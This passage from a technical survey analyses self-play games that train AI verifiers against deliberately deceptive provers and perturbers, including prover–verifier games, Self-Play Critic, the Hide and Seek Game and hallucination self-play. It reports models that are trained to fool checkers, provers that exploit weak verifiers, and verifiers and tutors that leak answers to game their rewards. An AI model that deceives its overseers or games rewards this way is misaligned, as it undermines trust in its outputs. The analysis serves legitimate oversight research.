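One variant of the game had no assigned deceiver, and the prover was rewarded only with the verifier's score. The prover trained until it exploited the verifier so thoroughly that fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, and its solutions were then added to the next verifier's training data. The verifiers generally became harder for this kind of prover to exploit, but they didn't always resist provers trained specifically to deceive. Human accuracy showed no significant change, though those judgements came from the same flawed pilot. So a verifier can become somewhat more robust by training on errors the prover wasn't told to make, but only the version with two roles has evidence of an improvement for human readers.

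### The legibility tax

The helpful prover wrote clearer solutions but was less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". As the model trained only for correctness improved, its solutions grew longer, worked each problem out in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right number.

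In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the legibility tax at about 20 percentage points. The prover trained in the game reached 60% accuracy and the one trained only for correctness reached 80%, so the first got twice as many problems wrong. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half of the possible gain, which implies that the starting model solved roughly 40% of the problems.

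As background for their term, they cite Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). The post defines a broader "performance tax", meaning any loss of performance caused by aligning a model, and doesn't discuss legibility. Leike suggests measuring this tax by the extra computation needed to recover the lost performance. If a model has to attempt every task twice and keep the better attempt, the tax is 100%. Leike argues that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. The tax would matter less for AI systems that work on alignment research, since they don't have to compete for customers.

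A likely cause of the tax is that the prover works out the answer in the same steps that the verifier reads, so training it to write for a weak reader also restricts how it can reason. The two roles may also interfere with each other. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover.

Kirchner and colleagues think their figure may overstate the accuracy lost by making solutions readable, because one model could reason in any form and a second could turn the result into a readable proof.

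### Leaving the solver alone

Kim and Lee built this arrangement. They first train a solver solely for correct answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, uses the problem and the solver's working to write a solution that a small verifier can check.

The translator has a faithful role and a sneaky role. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's final answer, even if that answer is wrong. In the sneaky role, it also receives the correct answer and must write a convincing solution that ends in a different one. Kim and Lee supply the correct answer so that the translator doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid. The verifier still has to predict whether the final answer is right.

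Here v′ is the verifier's score for a translation compared with other attempts at the same task, rescaled so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. For a translation that fits its role and has v′ above zero,

faithful reward = v′ if the solver was right, −v′ if the solver was wrong

sneaky reward = v′

Everything else earns −2. The minus sign discourages the faithful translator from making a wrong answer look very convincing. As in the earlier game, the models return to their starting weights each round while the verifier's data accumulate, but here each round's data count twice as much in the mixture as the previous round's.

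The solver and translator were both versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. On 1,024 test problems in grade-school mathematics, the accuracy was as follows:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Trained solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's rerun of the earlier game | 22.3% |

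The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy barely fell. The gap between 56.9% and 22.3% is a less reliable measure of the benefit. Kim and Lee changed several details of the earlier game, used much weaker models than OpenAI had, and stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. They also note that the prover in their rerun had no space to reason before writing its proof, which may partly explain its poor score.

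Preserving accuracy is also the easy part of the task, since a translator that copied the solver's working word for word would score 57.0% without making anything easier to check. No people judged the translations, and Kim and Lee have only indirect evidence that they became easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured.

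One of the paper's samples shows, though it is only a single example, that a shorter solution isn't necessarily easier to check. In the problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, for a total of 168. The untrained faithful translator was wordy, but it showed the addition 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translation gave 42 for the first day and 126 for the second, then stated the answer as 168 without adding them. The sneaky translation from the same round had the same two steps but gave the answer as 126. Both left out the addition, which is the step where they differ, so a reader has to supply it.

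The verifier is also still essential, because the solver got 43% of the problems wrong and a faithful translator passes those errors on. Kim and Lee report accuracy and faithfulness, but not how often the final verifier catches the solver's mistakes.

### Writing a wrong solution or editing a right one

A perturber that writes a whole solution from scratch can make mistakes that span several steps. It can misread the question and then reason consistently from the misreading, or choose a method that doesn't apply. It also doesn't need a correct solution to alter, only a known final answer to check its own against. Changing one step, as in Chen and colleagues' game, allows fewer kinds of mistakes, but the designer knows exactly where the change is and can train the verifier on that step.

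Because the provers write whole solutions, their texts can differ in length, tone, layout and word choice as well as in correctness. The helpful prover's solutions are mostly correct and the sneaky prover's are mostly wrong, so a verifier can score well by using these differences to recognise which prover wrote the text. Anil and colleagues had worried about this "tell". A verifier that relied on it would be useless against natural errors, which come in the same style as correct work.

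Kirchner and colleagues found the problem in their own game when they trained a very small model to distinguish the helpful prover's solutions from the sneaky prover's. By the end of the first round, it could pick out the sneaky prover's solution from a pair almost every time. Such a small model was probably relying on surface features, and the verifier could have done the same. In the last round, the small model did little better than guessing.

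The reward rule seems to have made the difference. Under an alternative rule, a solution that fitted its prover's role received the verifier's score, and any other received a fixed −2. The two provers remained easy to tell apart throughout training, and the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this rule lets each prover settle quickly into its own style. Their main rule instead penalizes every solution that is less convincing than average, so once the verifier associates a style with wrong answers, the sneaky prover is strongly pushed to drop it. But they hadn't tuned the alternative as carefully, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

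Editing a correct solution avoids much of this because the rest of the text stays the same, although the edit itself can still leave traces. A middle option is to let the deceiver see the honest text before writing its own. *Prover-Verifier Games for AI Control*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that the verifier then relies less on style.

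## Self-Play Critic: one wrong step in a mathematical solution

In Self-Play Critic (SPC), Chen and colleagues train a perturber to alter one step of a correct solution and a verifier to judge that step. Both players start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. The perturber receives a problem, the solution so far and the latest step, which is correct. It chooses one of five types of error: faulty logic, a miscalculation, a misreading of the problem's conditions, a wrong rule or formula, or a wrong approach. It then explains how it will introduce the error and writes the altered step.

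In one of the paper's examples, the solver converts the binary number 1011001 to base 4. The correct result is 1121, which is 89 in decimal. The perturber introduces a miscalculation by writing 11121, which is 345, and the verifier identifies the extra digit.

The verifier receives the problem and the solution up to and including the step it must judge. It summarises the approach so far, comments on the latest step and ends with "correct" or "incorrect". Judging a given step is easier than searching a whole solution for an error, but the verifier can't use a contradiction in a later step as a clue.

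### The human labels behind the game

Before the game began, both models learned their roles from PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 model-written steps that people had marked as correct or wrong. The paper's abstract presents SPC as removing the need for people to label individual steps, but this is true only of the game itself.

To prepare the perturber, Chen and colleagues took pairs of steps from PRM800K, one correct and one wrong, that continued the same partial solution. GPT-4 wrote out how to turn the correct step into the wrong one, which gave the perturber 13,000 examples to imitate. To prepare the verifier, they had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, write long critiques of PRM800K steps. GPT-4o condensed the critiques, and they kept the 21,800 whose verdicts matched the human labels. The steps were evenly split between correct and wrong before this filtering, which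 left 9,400 correct steps and 12,400 wrong ones.

The main test was *ProcessBench* (2024), a set of 3,400 model-written solutions in which people have marked the errors. Preparing the verifier by imitation raised its accuracy from 62.8% to 70.8%. The game then added 6.9 points, which shows that a verifier can keep improving after training on labelled data. Chen and colleagues report no game between unprepared copies, so it remains unknown whether the method works without human-labelled steps.

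### When an altered step counts as wrong

The validity check relies on a third model, the solver, which wrote the original solution. It must reach the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. With eight attempts from each step, the rule works like this:

| Right answers from the original step | Right answers from the altered step | Decision |
|---|---|---|
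| 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | Keep |
| 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 | Discard, because the solver recovered once |
| 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | Discard, because the solver is too unreliable |

The 75% condition is meant to keep the check from labeling harmless edits as errors. If the solver still succeeds 75% of the time after a harmless edit, the chance that it fails eight times in a row is 0.25⁸, or about one in 65,000. If it succeeded only 20% of the time, the chance would be 0.8⁸, or about one in six.

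Studies of similar checks support both cut-offs. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels produced by solvers with the human labels in ProcessBench. Solvers often failed after a correct step on problems they seldom solved, and the labels were cleaner on problems they usually solved. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tried several cut-offs for calling a step wrong. The verifiers did best when a step counted as wrong only if all eight attempts to continue from it failed.

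This strict check discards many real errors because the solver may correct them. Ding and colleagues found that a capable mathematics model often did so. The check also rejects every edit when the solver can't reliably finish the problem, so the verifier gets little practice on the hardest problems.

Errors that leave the final answer unchanged are also lost. A solver might divide by a quantity that could be zero, or prove only a special case, and still reach the right answer. Such errors are common on hard problems. ProcessBench's annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of correct-answer solutions to grade-school problems, 18.8% for competition problems from MATH, and 51.8% for olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

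SPC at least discards these edits instead of labelling them correct. Such labels can make a verifier much worse at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues trained one verifier on labels based on whether a solver still reached the right answer. In ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, it found the wrong step only 3.8% of the time on average, compared with 38.2% for the same base model trained on PRM800K's human labels. SPC may still have a milder version of this problem, because its clean steps come from solutions that reached the right answer, and some of those steps may be flawed.

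An edited step can also pass the check even if it is true. A true but misleading step might make the solver fail every time, and one of the five error types, "incorrect approach", makes this more likely. A verifier that rejects such steps could still help guide a solver, but it would no longer measure only whether the mathematics is right.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) describes a similar game that instead checks each altered step against a reference solution, using automatic measures such as text similarity, matching names and numbers, and the order of operations. This check can keep errors that don't affect the answer. In one case, the verifier flagged a solver for cancelling a factor that was zero at the point in question, even though the final answer was right. But every problem needs a worked solution, and a correct step that takes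 a different route could be counted as an error. The verifier also tended to accept theorems used where their conditions didn't hold, perhaps because the perturber seldom managed to plant that kind of mistake.

### Rewards and training data

As in the example with the two odd numbers, the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a failed validity check counts as a loss for the perturber.

The training is offline, which means that Chen and colleagues first play and record a round of games, then train on that fixed record. This lets them choose how many examples of each outcome to include. In each round, the perturber trains on 6,000 edits, divided equally among three outcomes:

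- The edit failed the validity check.
- The edit passed, but the verifier caught the error.
- The edit passed and the verifier missed the error.

The average reward in this mixture is (1 − 1 − 1) ÷ 3, or −1/3. Training subtracts this average, so a successful edit counts as +4/3 and a failed one as −2/3. Successful edits would be scarce without this selection. In the team's tests with one solver, 21.5% of the original perturber's edits passed the check and 20.6% of those fooled the original verifier, so about 4.4% of all its edits succeeded.

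The verifier trains on 6,400 verdicts from the first round and 6,800 from the second. Half of the verdicts are right and half are wrong, but the steps they judge need not be split evenly between correct and incorrect. Chen and colleagues have the verifier judge each altered step four times, so they can often pair a right verdict with a wrong one on the same step. Training on such pairs raised ProcessBench accuracy to 76.8% in the first round, compared with 75.0% without pairing.

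Chen and colleagues also tested whether the perturber needs to learn from edits that fail the validity check. They removed those edits from its training data, so it learned only which valid errors fooled the verifier. After one round, 12.1% of its edits passed the check, compared with 25.4% under normal training and 21.5% before the game.

This is likely because the easiest way to make an error less noticeable is to shrink it until it is no longer an error, and nothing in this version penalized that. But this doesn't explain why the valid edits also fooled the original verifier less often, 19.6% of the time compared with 32.5% under normal training.

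### Results on natural errors

Chen and colleagues tested the verifier on natural errors from three human-labelled collections. Half the steps in the tests were correct and half were wrong, so guessing would score 50%. Real work usually contains far fewer errors. SPC found DeltaBench the hardest. DeltaBench contains long reasoning from models such as DeepSeek's R1, while the solutions in SPC's training games were short.

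| Test | Before the game | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, average | 70.8% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| PRM800K, average | 71.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| PRM800K, wrong steps caught | 74.2% | 86.1% | 76.9% |
| PRM800K, correct steps accepted | 67.8% | 59.4% | 74.8% |
| DeltaBench, average | 54.9% | 58.8% | 60.5% |
| DeltaBench, wrong steps caught | 64.0% | 49.3% | 52.8% |
| DeltaBench, correct steps accepted | 45.9% | 68.4% | 68.2% |

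The averages rose on all three, so practice on planted errors transferred to natural ones. George's open models had shown little of this transfer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model that had drafted SPC's training critiques, scored 75.2% on ProcessBench. SPC scored below that before the game and above it afterward.

The separate figures for correct and wrong steps are less encouraging. On DeltaBench, the verifier caught fewer errors after the game than before, and its average rose only because it raised far fewer false alarms. On PRM800K, it became much stricter in the first round and more lenient in the second, and its recall on wrong steps rose by only 2.7 points overall. Chen and colleagues don't give separate figures for ProcessBench, so the improvement there could also come largely from accepting more correct steps. Missing 47% of the errors in long reasoning is a serious weakness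 in an overseer, whatever its average score.

The second round's gain on ProcessBench is also small, about 31 of the 3,400 test steps, and could easily be chance. The first round's gain, about 200 steps, is much more convincing.

SPC scored well for a small model in early 2025, but it had not been compared with the strongest reasoning models of the time. The original ProcessBench task is to find the first wrong step in a whole solution, or to say that there is none. On that task, *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini and 61.9 for GPT-4o. The paper's own 14-billion-parameter verifier, which learned first from planted errors and then from human-labelled steps, scored 75.8. These scores aren't directly comparable with SPC's, because SPC judges single steps. But GPT-4o got 70.1% on SPC's version of the test, so o1-mini would probably have done considerably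 better than SPC.

### Checking a solver while it works

Chen and colleagues also used the verifier to guide other models. The solver writes one step at a time, and the verifier checks each step before the solver continues. If the verifier rejects a step, the solver rewrites it, up to five times. This suits a verifier that rejects some correct steps, since the solver can usually just try again.

The paper tests this on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and compares it with self-consistency, which takes the most common of the solver's five answers to each problem.

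| Solver | Alone | With SPC | Majority of five | Majority of five, each guided by SPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.0% | 54.5% | 55.6% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 78.0% | 83.0% | 82.0% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 87.7% | 92.3% | 92.2% | 94.0% |

SPC helped all three solvers, including one more than four times its size. A majority vote without a verifier helped about as much, but combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. A verifier trained directly on PRM800K's human labels, when combined with voting, reached 60.4%, 84.6% and 91.8%, which was 0.6 to 2.4 points below SPC with voting.

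The results on AIME 2024, a harder competition, are too noisy to add much. With voting, SPC brought the Qwen solver to 23.3%, compared with 16.7% for the verifier trained on human labels, a difference of two problems out of 30. Without voting, SPC lowered the DeepSeek model's score from 53.8% to 52.6%.

### Why the updated players were a bad match

SPC's most interesting result came from a failed second round. After one round of training, the verifier had pulled well ahead of the perturber. The table gives the share of each perturber's edits that passed the validity check, and how often the valid ones fooled each verifier, using the figures in Chen and colleagues' conference version of the paper:

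| Perturber | Edits that passed the check | Fooled the original verifier | Fooled the round-one verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.5% | 20.6% | 12.1% |
| After round one | 25.4% | 32.5% | 13.2% |
| After round two | 33.6% | 30.3% | 14.8% |

Chen and colleagues then played the two updated models against each other. The perturber won only 13.2% of the games. When they trained the verifier on them, together with the first round's data, its ProcessBench accuracy fell from 76.8% to 72.0%.

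They then matched the updated perturber with the original verifier, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. They retrained the original verifier on the games from both rounds, and it reached 77.7%. The original verifier played both rounds without being updated in between, and the final verifier played in neither.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the verifier learned little from such a one-sided game and overfitted to the data. The drop looks real because it amounts to about 160 test steps, and a version of the method without paired verdicts also fell in its second round, from 75.0% to 71.6%. But the experiment doesn't establish that the imbalance caused the drop.

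Mislabelled edits could produce the same pattern, since they make up a growing share of the misses as the verifier improves, whether or not the perturber is fixed. Suppose 5% of the edits that pass the validity check are harmless, and the verifier rightly accepts all of them but each is recorded as a miss. These false misses are about 15% of the total when the verifier misses 32.5% of edits, and about 38% when it misses 13.2%. The 5% is illustrative, since Chen and colleagues did not have people check the edits.

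The source of the verdicts may matter too. In the successful run, the original verifier trained on its own right and wrong verdicts. In the failed run, the new verdicts came from the updated verifier, and the paper is unclear about which version trained on them. If it was the original, it was learning from another model's verdicts. Training the same verifier against perturbers of different strengths would separate these explanations.

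The results also don't show how closely matched the two models need to be. The perturber fooled the verifier only 20.6% of the time in the first round, yet that round produced the largest gain of any. If balance is what matters, the mismatch becomes a problem at some success rate between 20.6% and 13.2%.

Using an older verifier kept the games competitive but made them less useful for finding the newer verifier's weaknesses, because the perturber could earn its reward with errors that the newer verifier would already catch. Even after two rounds, the perturber's valid edits fooled the round-one verifier only 14.8% of the time.

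A stronger perturber might solve this without going back to an older opponent. Juneja and colleagues found that a larger perturber improved the results more than a larger verifier did. However, their larger model was Llama-2-13B, which is older than the Llama-3.1-8B it replaced, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of size than of skill.

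## Hide and Seek Game: a diagnoser that sees the right answer

SPC rewards its verifier only for judging a step correctly. Zou and colleagues' Hide and Seek Game also rewards its verifier when another model can use the diagnosis to correct the solution. This is sensible, because a diagnosis that leads to a correction has probably identified the real mistake. But the verifier reads the reference answer before writing the diagnosis, so it can also earn the reward by passing the answer to the other model.

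### Who sees what

One Qwen3-4B model plays both perturber and verifier under different instructions. The perturber receives only the problem and writes a complete but incorrect solution, as Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover does. The validity check compares the solution's final answer with the reference answer, so an accidental mistake earns the same reward as a deliberate one.

The verifier compares the wrong solution with the reference answer and writes a diagnosis. Zou and colleagues published its instructions in the *Model Card for Hide and Seek Game (HSG) Framework*. The verifier must praise what is good in the solution, locate the error, name its type, list the relevant knowledge and ask a guiding question. It must not reveal the correct answer directly.

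A second model, the corrector, stays fixed during training. It receives the wrong solution, the description of the error and the guiding question, and tries to write a correct solution. It doesn't receive the original problem, so it has to reconstruct the problem from the wrong solution and the diagnosis.

### A reward inside a reward

Zou and colleagues build every reward from one formula:

R = max(main, 0.05) × (0.6 + 0.4 × secondary)

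The model receives between 60% and 100% of the main reward, depending on the secondary reward. The floor of 0.05 ensures that the secondary reward still has some effect when the model fails at its main task.

The verifier earns its main reward for correctly saying whether the solution contains an error, with deductions for bad format or length. Its secondary reward is 1 if the corrector then reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. A well-formatted diagnosis that correctly reports an error but doesn't lead to a correction earns 1 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0) = 0.6.

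The perturber earns its main reward when the final answer is wrong, again with deductions for format and length. Its secondary reward is calculated with the same formula, using 1 minus the verifier's reward as the main part and the corrector's failure as the secondary part. In the example above, the verifier earned 0.6, so the perturber's secondary reward is 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.4, and its total is 1 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.76.

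For a wrong solution with no deductions, the main outcomes are:

| What happened | Perturber | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier reports an error, correction succeeds | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Verifier reports an error, correction fails | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Verifier reports no error, correction fails | 0.99 | 0.03 |

The perturber earns at most 0.05 if its answer is right, so it first learns to be wrong, and then to be wrong in ways that are hard to diagnose and correct. The game isn't zero-sum, because the perturber still earns 0.61 for an error that gets corrected. But training compares the eight attempts in a group with one another, so the 0.61 doesn't help the perturber once all eight are wrong, when it is the lowest of the three scores in the table.

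For the verifier's turn, Zou and colleagues choose the solution that earned the perturber the most reward and have the verifier diagnose it eight times. The verifier therefore practices on the hardest errors but almost never sees a correct solution, because correct solutions earn the perturber so little. Once the perturber can reliably produce wrong answers, the verifier can get every verdict right by always reporting an error. Then only format, length and whether the corrector reaches the right answer distinguish one diagnosis from another.

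### Errors that are harder to correct

To test the perturber, Zou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three ways and had five models diagnose and correct the resulting errors on 94 problems from a collection called NuminaMath-TIR. The five were three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o. This is how often correction failed on average:

| How the perturber learned | Correction failed |
|---|---|
| Hide and Seek Game | 56.2% |
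| Reward for fooling a separate rating model | 38.5% |
| Reward for wrong answers, with no opponent | 27.4% |

The gaps are large, and the game clearly produced errors that were harder for these models to correct. Its perturber had an advantage, though, because it was the only one that had trained against a corrector. An error can also be easy to notice but hard to correct, particularly if the corrector can't see the original problem. If the wrong solution omits or misstates a number, the corrector may have no way to recover it.

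The second row is Zou and colleagues' version of Kirchner and colleagues' method. It uses an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, as the rater instead of a verifier retrained every round, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the Hide and Seek Game would do against the full prover–verifier game.

Zou and colleagues explain the ranking by two kinds of trivial error. In a "result shift", the reasoning is right but the final answer doesn't follow from it, as when the working gives 12 but the stated answer is 14. In "explicit contamination", the text of the solution makes the error obvious, for instance by including a statement that it is wrong or by reaching the right result and then changing it. In the Hide and Seek Game, 92.6% of the solutions had neither kind of error. Training against the rating model produced explicit contamination 94.6% of the time, apparently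 because the rater gave high scores to solutions that included such statements or were right at first. With no opponent, 31.9% of the solutions had a result shift, and nearly half had at least one of the two kinds of error.

It makes sense that the game would suppress both, since a verifier and corrector can deal with them easily, and the perturber then gets its lowest score for a wrong answer. But trivial errors can't fully explain the ranking, because they were about twice as common with the rating model as with no opponent, yet the rating-model version's errors were harder to correct.

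The published example is also less subtle than one would expect from these figures. The problem is to find the area of a rectangle 10 cm long and 5 cm wide. The perturber correctly multiplies 10 by 5 to get 50, then subtracts 10 and divides by 2 for no reason, and answers 20. The game was supposed to remove this sort of error, where an obvious mistake follows a correct result. However, this is only one example, and such an easy problem leaves little room for a subtle error.

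### What the better diagnoses achieved

The paper's main claim is about the verifier. Each of the five models tried to correct the game's errors twice, once using its own diagnosis and once using the trained verifier's. The table gives the average share corrected across GSM8K, which contains grade-school problems, the MATH competition problems and NuminaMath-TIR:

| Model making the correction | With its own diagnosis | With the trained diagnosis | Gain in points |
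|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4% | 66.2% | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 66.0% | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.8% | 65.8% | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 53.2% | 70.0% | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 67.0% | 31.4 |

The test measures correction, not how often a diagnosis points to the right step, though Zou and colleagues describe these gains as higher accuracy in error diagnosis. All the solutions came from the trained perturber, which shares its weights with the trained verifier, so the results don't cover natural errors. The test also doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, which is a serious gap because training gave the verifier little reason to accept a correct solution.

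With the trained diagnosis, the five models score within about four points of one another, although DeepSeek V3 has more than 150 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B. The diagnosis seems to supply most of the information the corrector needs. This information could be an accurate account of the error, but it could also be the missing details of the problem or the answer itself.

GPT-4o corrected only 36.3% of the errors on GSM8K when it used its own diagnoses. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) reports that another large model, Llama 3.1-405B, scores 96.8% on GSM8K when solving the problems directly, so GPT-4o's low score also needs explaining. Zou and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is weak at diagnosis but good at using a diagnosis from elsewhere. If the corrector couldn't see the problem during this test either, another possible explanation is that GPT-4o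 left out information the corrector needed, whereas the trained verifier had 600 training steps to learn what to include.

Zou and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to compare each model's own diagnosis with the trained one on the 94 NuminaMath-TIR problems, swapping the order of the two diagnoses to reduce bias. Against Qwen3-4B's own diagnoses, the trained ones won 22 times, lost 4 times and tied 68 times. The other four comparisons had between 59 and 73 ties. The paper's "win rate" of 19.15% for Qwen3-4B is wins minus losses, divided by 94. When GPT-4o had a preference, it chose the trained diagnosis far more often, but it judged most pairs to be ties.

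### How the answer can reach the corrector

In the training formulas, the verifier receives the reference answer. Neither the paper nor the model card says whether the five models had that answer when they wrote their own diagnoses. If they didn't, the main comparison is between a verifier with the reference answer and verifiers without it.

Srivatsa and colleagues measured how much a key helps a model find the first wrong step. With a reference solution, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 63.6% on grade-school problems and from 39.3% to 43.7% on harder ones from PRM800K. These gains are much smaller than the 31 points in Zou and colleagues' test, and locating an error remains difficult even with the key. A verifier could therefore still learn from practicing with a key. But a key probably helps a corrector much more, because it contains the answer the corrector has to reach.

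Giving every model the key would make the comparison fairer but wouldn't rule out leakage, because only the trained verifier had been rewarded for successful corrections. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) shows how strong this incentive can be in an AI tutor trained on whether a simulated student succeeds. When its reward gave no weight to good teaching, the tutor achieved the highest student success rate by leaking answers. A larger penalty for poor teaching reduced the leaks but also lowered the student's success.

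The Hide and Seek Game tells the verifier not to reveal the answer, but instructions like this don't always work. In the tests for *DeepCritic* (2025), a reasoning model was told to stop at the first wrong step, but it often continued to the end of the problem and produced the correct answer. The paper lists that model's correction results separately.

Zou and colleagues' format score covers some "behavioral constraints", but the paper doesn't mention a check for leaked answers. Even if the score included one, the penalty would be too small, because a diagnosis that failed the format check but led to a correction would earn 0.62, while a properly formatted one that didn't lead to a correction would earn 0.60. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) sets a stricter rule for a tutor, which must not give the solution away either word for word or by leaving only trivial work. A language model checks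 the conversation for this, and the tutor must pass to earn the reward.

The rectangle example would probably fail that test. The verifier correctly identifies the needless subtraction and division, but its guiding question then gives the formula for area and the two lengths and asks for their product, so the corrector only has to multiply 10 by 5. Almost any hint would give away such an easy problem, so this example doesn't show that the verifier leaks answers to harder ones. Counting how many diagnoses contain the final answer, or all the numbers needed to calculate it, would be a simple way to check, but Zou and colleagues report no such count.

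A correct final answer doesn't prove that the corrector fixed the mistake, either. Srivatsa and colleagues gave models the reference solution and had them correct student solutions. Qwen2.5-72B-Math often left the first error in place, then added more false steps to reach the reference answer.

Rewarding corrections may still be useful. *RefCritic* (2025) describes a critic rewarded both for correct verdicts and for critiques that help a model improve its solution. The critic learned to identify wrong steps in ProcessBench's solutions, although its training included no labels for individual steps. Testing Zou and colleagues' verifier in the same way would show whether it had learned to find errors. Their experiment is good evidence that a game can train a model to plant errors that are hard to correct, but it doesn't establish that the verifier can find errors without the key.

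### Checking without the key

Without an answer key, Qwen3-4B can be a poor judge of solutions. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had the model judge its own answers to GSM8K problems and trained it to produce answers that it would accept. Zhou kept accuracy low by limiting how much the model could reason when answering. The original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers the model gave before training and about 90% of those it gave afterward, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

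Telling the judge to work out the answer itself made little difference while it could use the proposed answer as a guide, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2%. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The method works well when the judge can solve the problem but protects much less when it can't.

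In the model card's example, the verifier also gets a reference solution, but the same Qwen3-4B model writes it first, under "helpful" instructions, so it doesn't come from an answer key. The verifier is told that this reference may be wrong. This version could check problems that have no known answer, but Zou and colleagues don't report separate results for it.

Another option is to use the key only to prepare the training data. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a correct solution to each problem and had it critique other solutions to the same problem. Without the correct solution, the model often approved wrong steps. They discarded critiques whose corrections failed a further check by the model, partly to remove those that approved every step and then rejected only the final answer. About half remained,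 and they trained the model on a balanced selection of 170,000 of these, without showing it the correct solutions.

The trained model also worked when tested without references. On PRM800K and ProcessBench, its average F1 score rose from 37.8 to 45.0, although the gain on PRM800K alone was less than one point. Tang and colleagues had also tried making training data by planting errors in correct solutions and having the model critique them, with limited success.

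## Hallucination Self-Play: unsupported claims where no exact check exists

The mathematical games could all rely on a known final answer, but much of the text that people want checked has none. A common example is a chatbot that answers questions from documents, such as search results or a company's records. The user needs to know whether the documents support its answers. Researchers call an unsupported claim a hallucination. In Hallucination Self-Play, Yang and colleagues train a verifier to catch hallucinations by playing it against a perturber that writes them.

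Natural hallucinations can be subtle. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, collected nearly 18,000 responses from six language models and had people mark the unsupported passages. In one example, the source gives weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasounds, and weeks 24 to 30 as the best time for pictures. The model recommended weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures, using numbers that are in the source but belong to a different statement.

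### Why neither a test nor a solver can decide

A program can test altered code by running it, and Self-Play Critic can test an altered step by having a solver continue from it. An unsupported claim produces no comparable result to check. If a chatbot gives the wrong weeks for an ultrasound, someone has to read the answer and its source and decide whether the source supports the answer.

A claim can be true and still unsupported, so looking up the facts doesn't settle whether a model hallucinated either. If a model writes that a restaurant takes credit cards and the source doesn't mention it, Niu and colleagues count the claim as a hallucination even if it's true.

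Even careful readers disagree about which claims are unsupported. Two annotators agreed on the labels for 91.8% of the RAGTruth responses, but for only 78.8% of the marked passages. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking collections and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. One ambiguous case depended on whether the reader knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

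The verifier can't do the validity check itself. A planted error succeeds when the verifier takes it for a supported claim, so a verifier that also decided which errors were real would throw out the ones it most needed to learn from. Using another small model as the judge risks the problem Zhou found, where the judge accepts wrong answers because they are convincing.

### A reward for errors that are sometimes caught

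Both players start from the same base model. The perturber receives a question and some passages from HotpotQA, a collection of questions with short known answers. Its instructions are to write a plausible answer that contradicts the passages or adds something they don't support. The verifier then judges the claim ten times, with enough randomness for its verdicts to differ. If it catches the claim in a share s of those tries, the perturber earns

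reward = 0 if s = 0, and 1 − s otherwise

Over ten tries, a claim that the verifier never catches gets a reward of 0, one it catches twice gets 0.8, and one it catches nine times gets 0.1. The highest possible reward is 0.9, for a claim it catches once. A zero-sum rule would instead give the highest reward to claims the verifier never catches.

Ten tries give only a rough estimate of how hard a claim is to catch, and this changes what the rule encourages. If the verifier catches a claim with probability p on each try, the average reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)¹⁰, where the last term accounts for claims that escape all ten tries and earn nothing.

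| Chance of a catch on each try | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.55 |
| 23% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The average peaks at about 23%, so the perturber does best with claims that the verifier catches nearly a quarter of the time.

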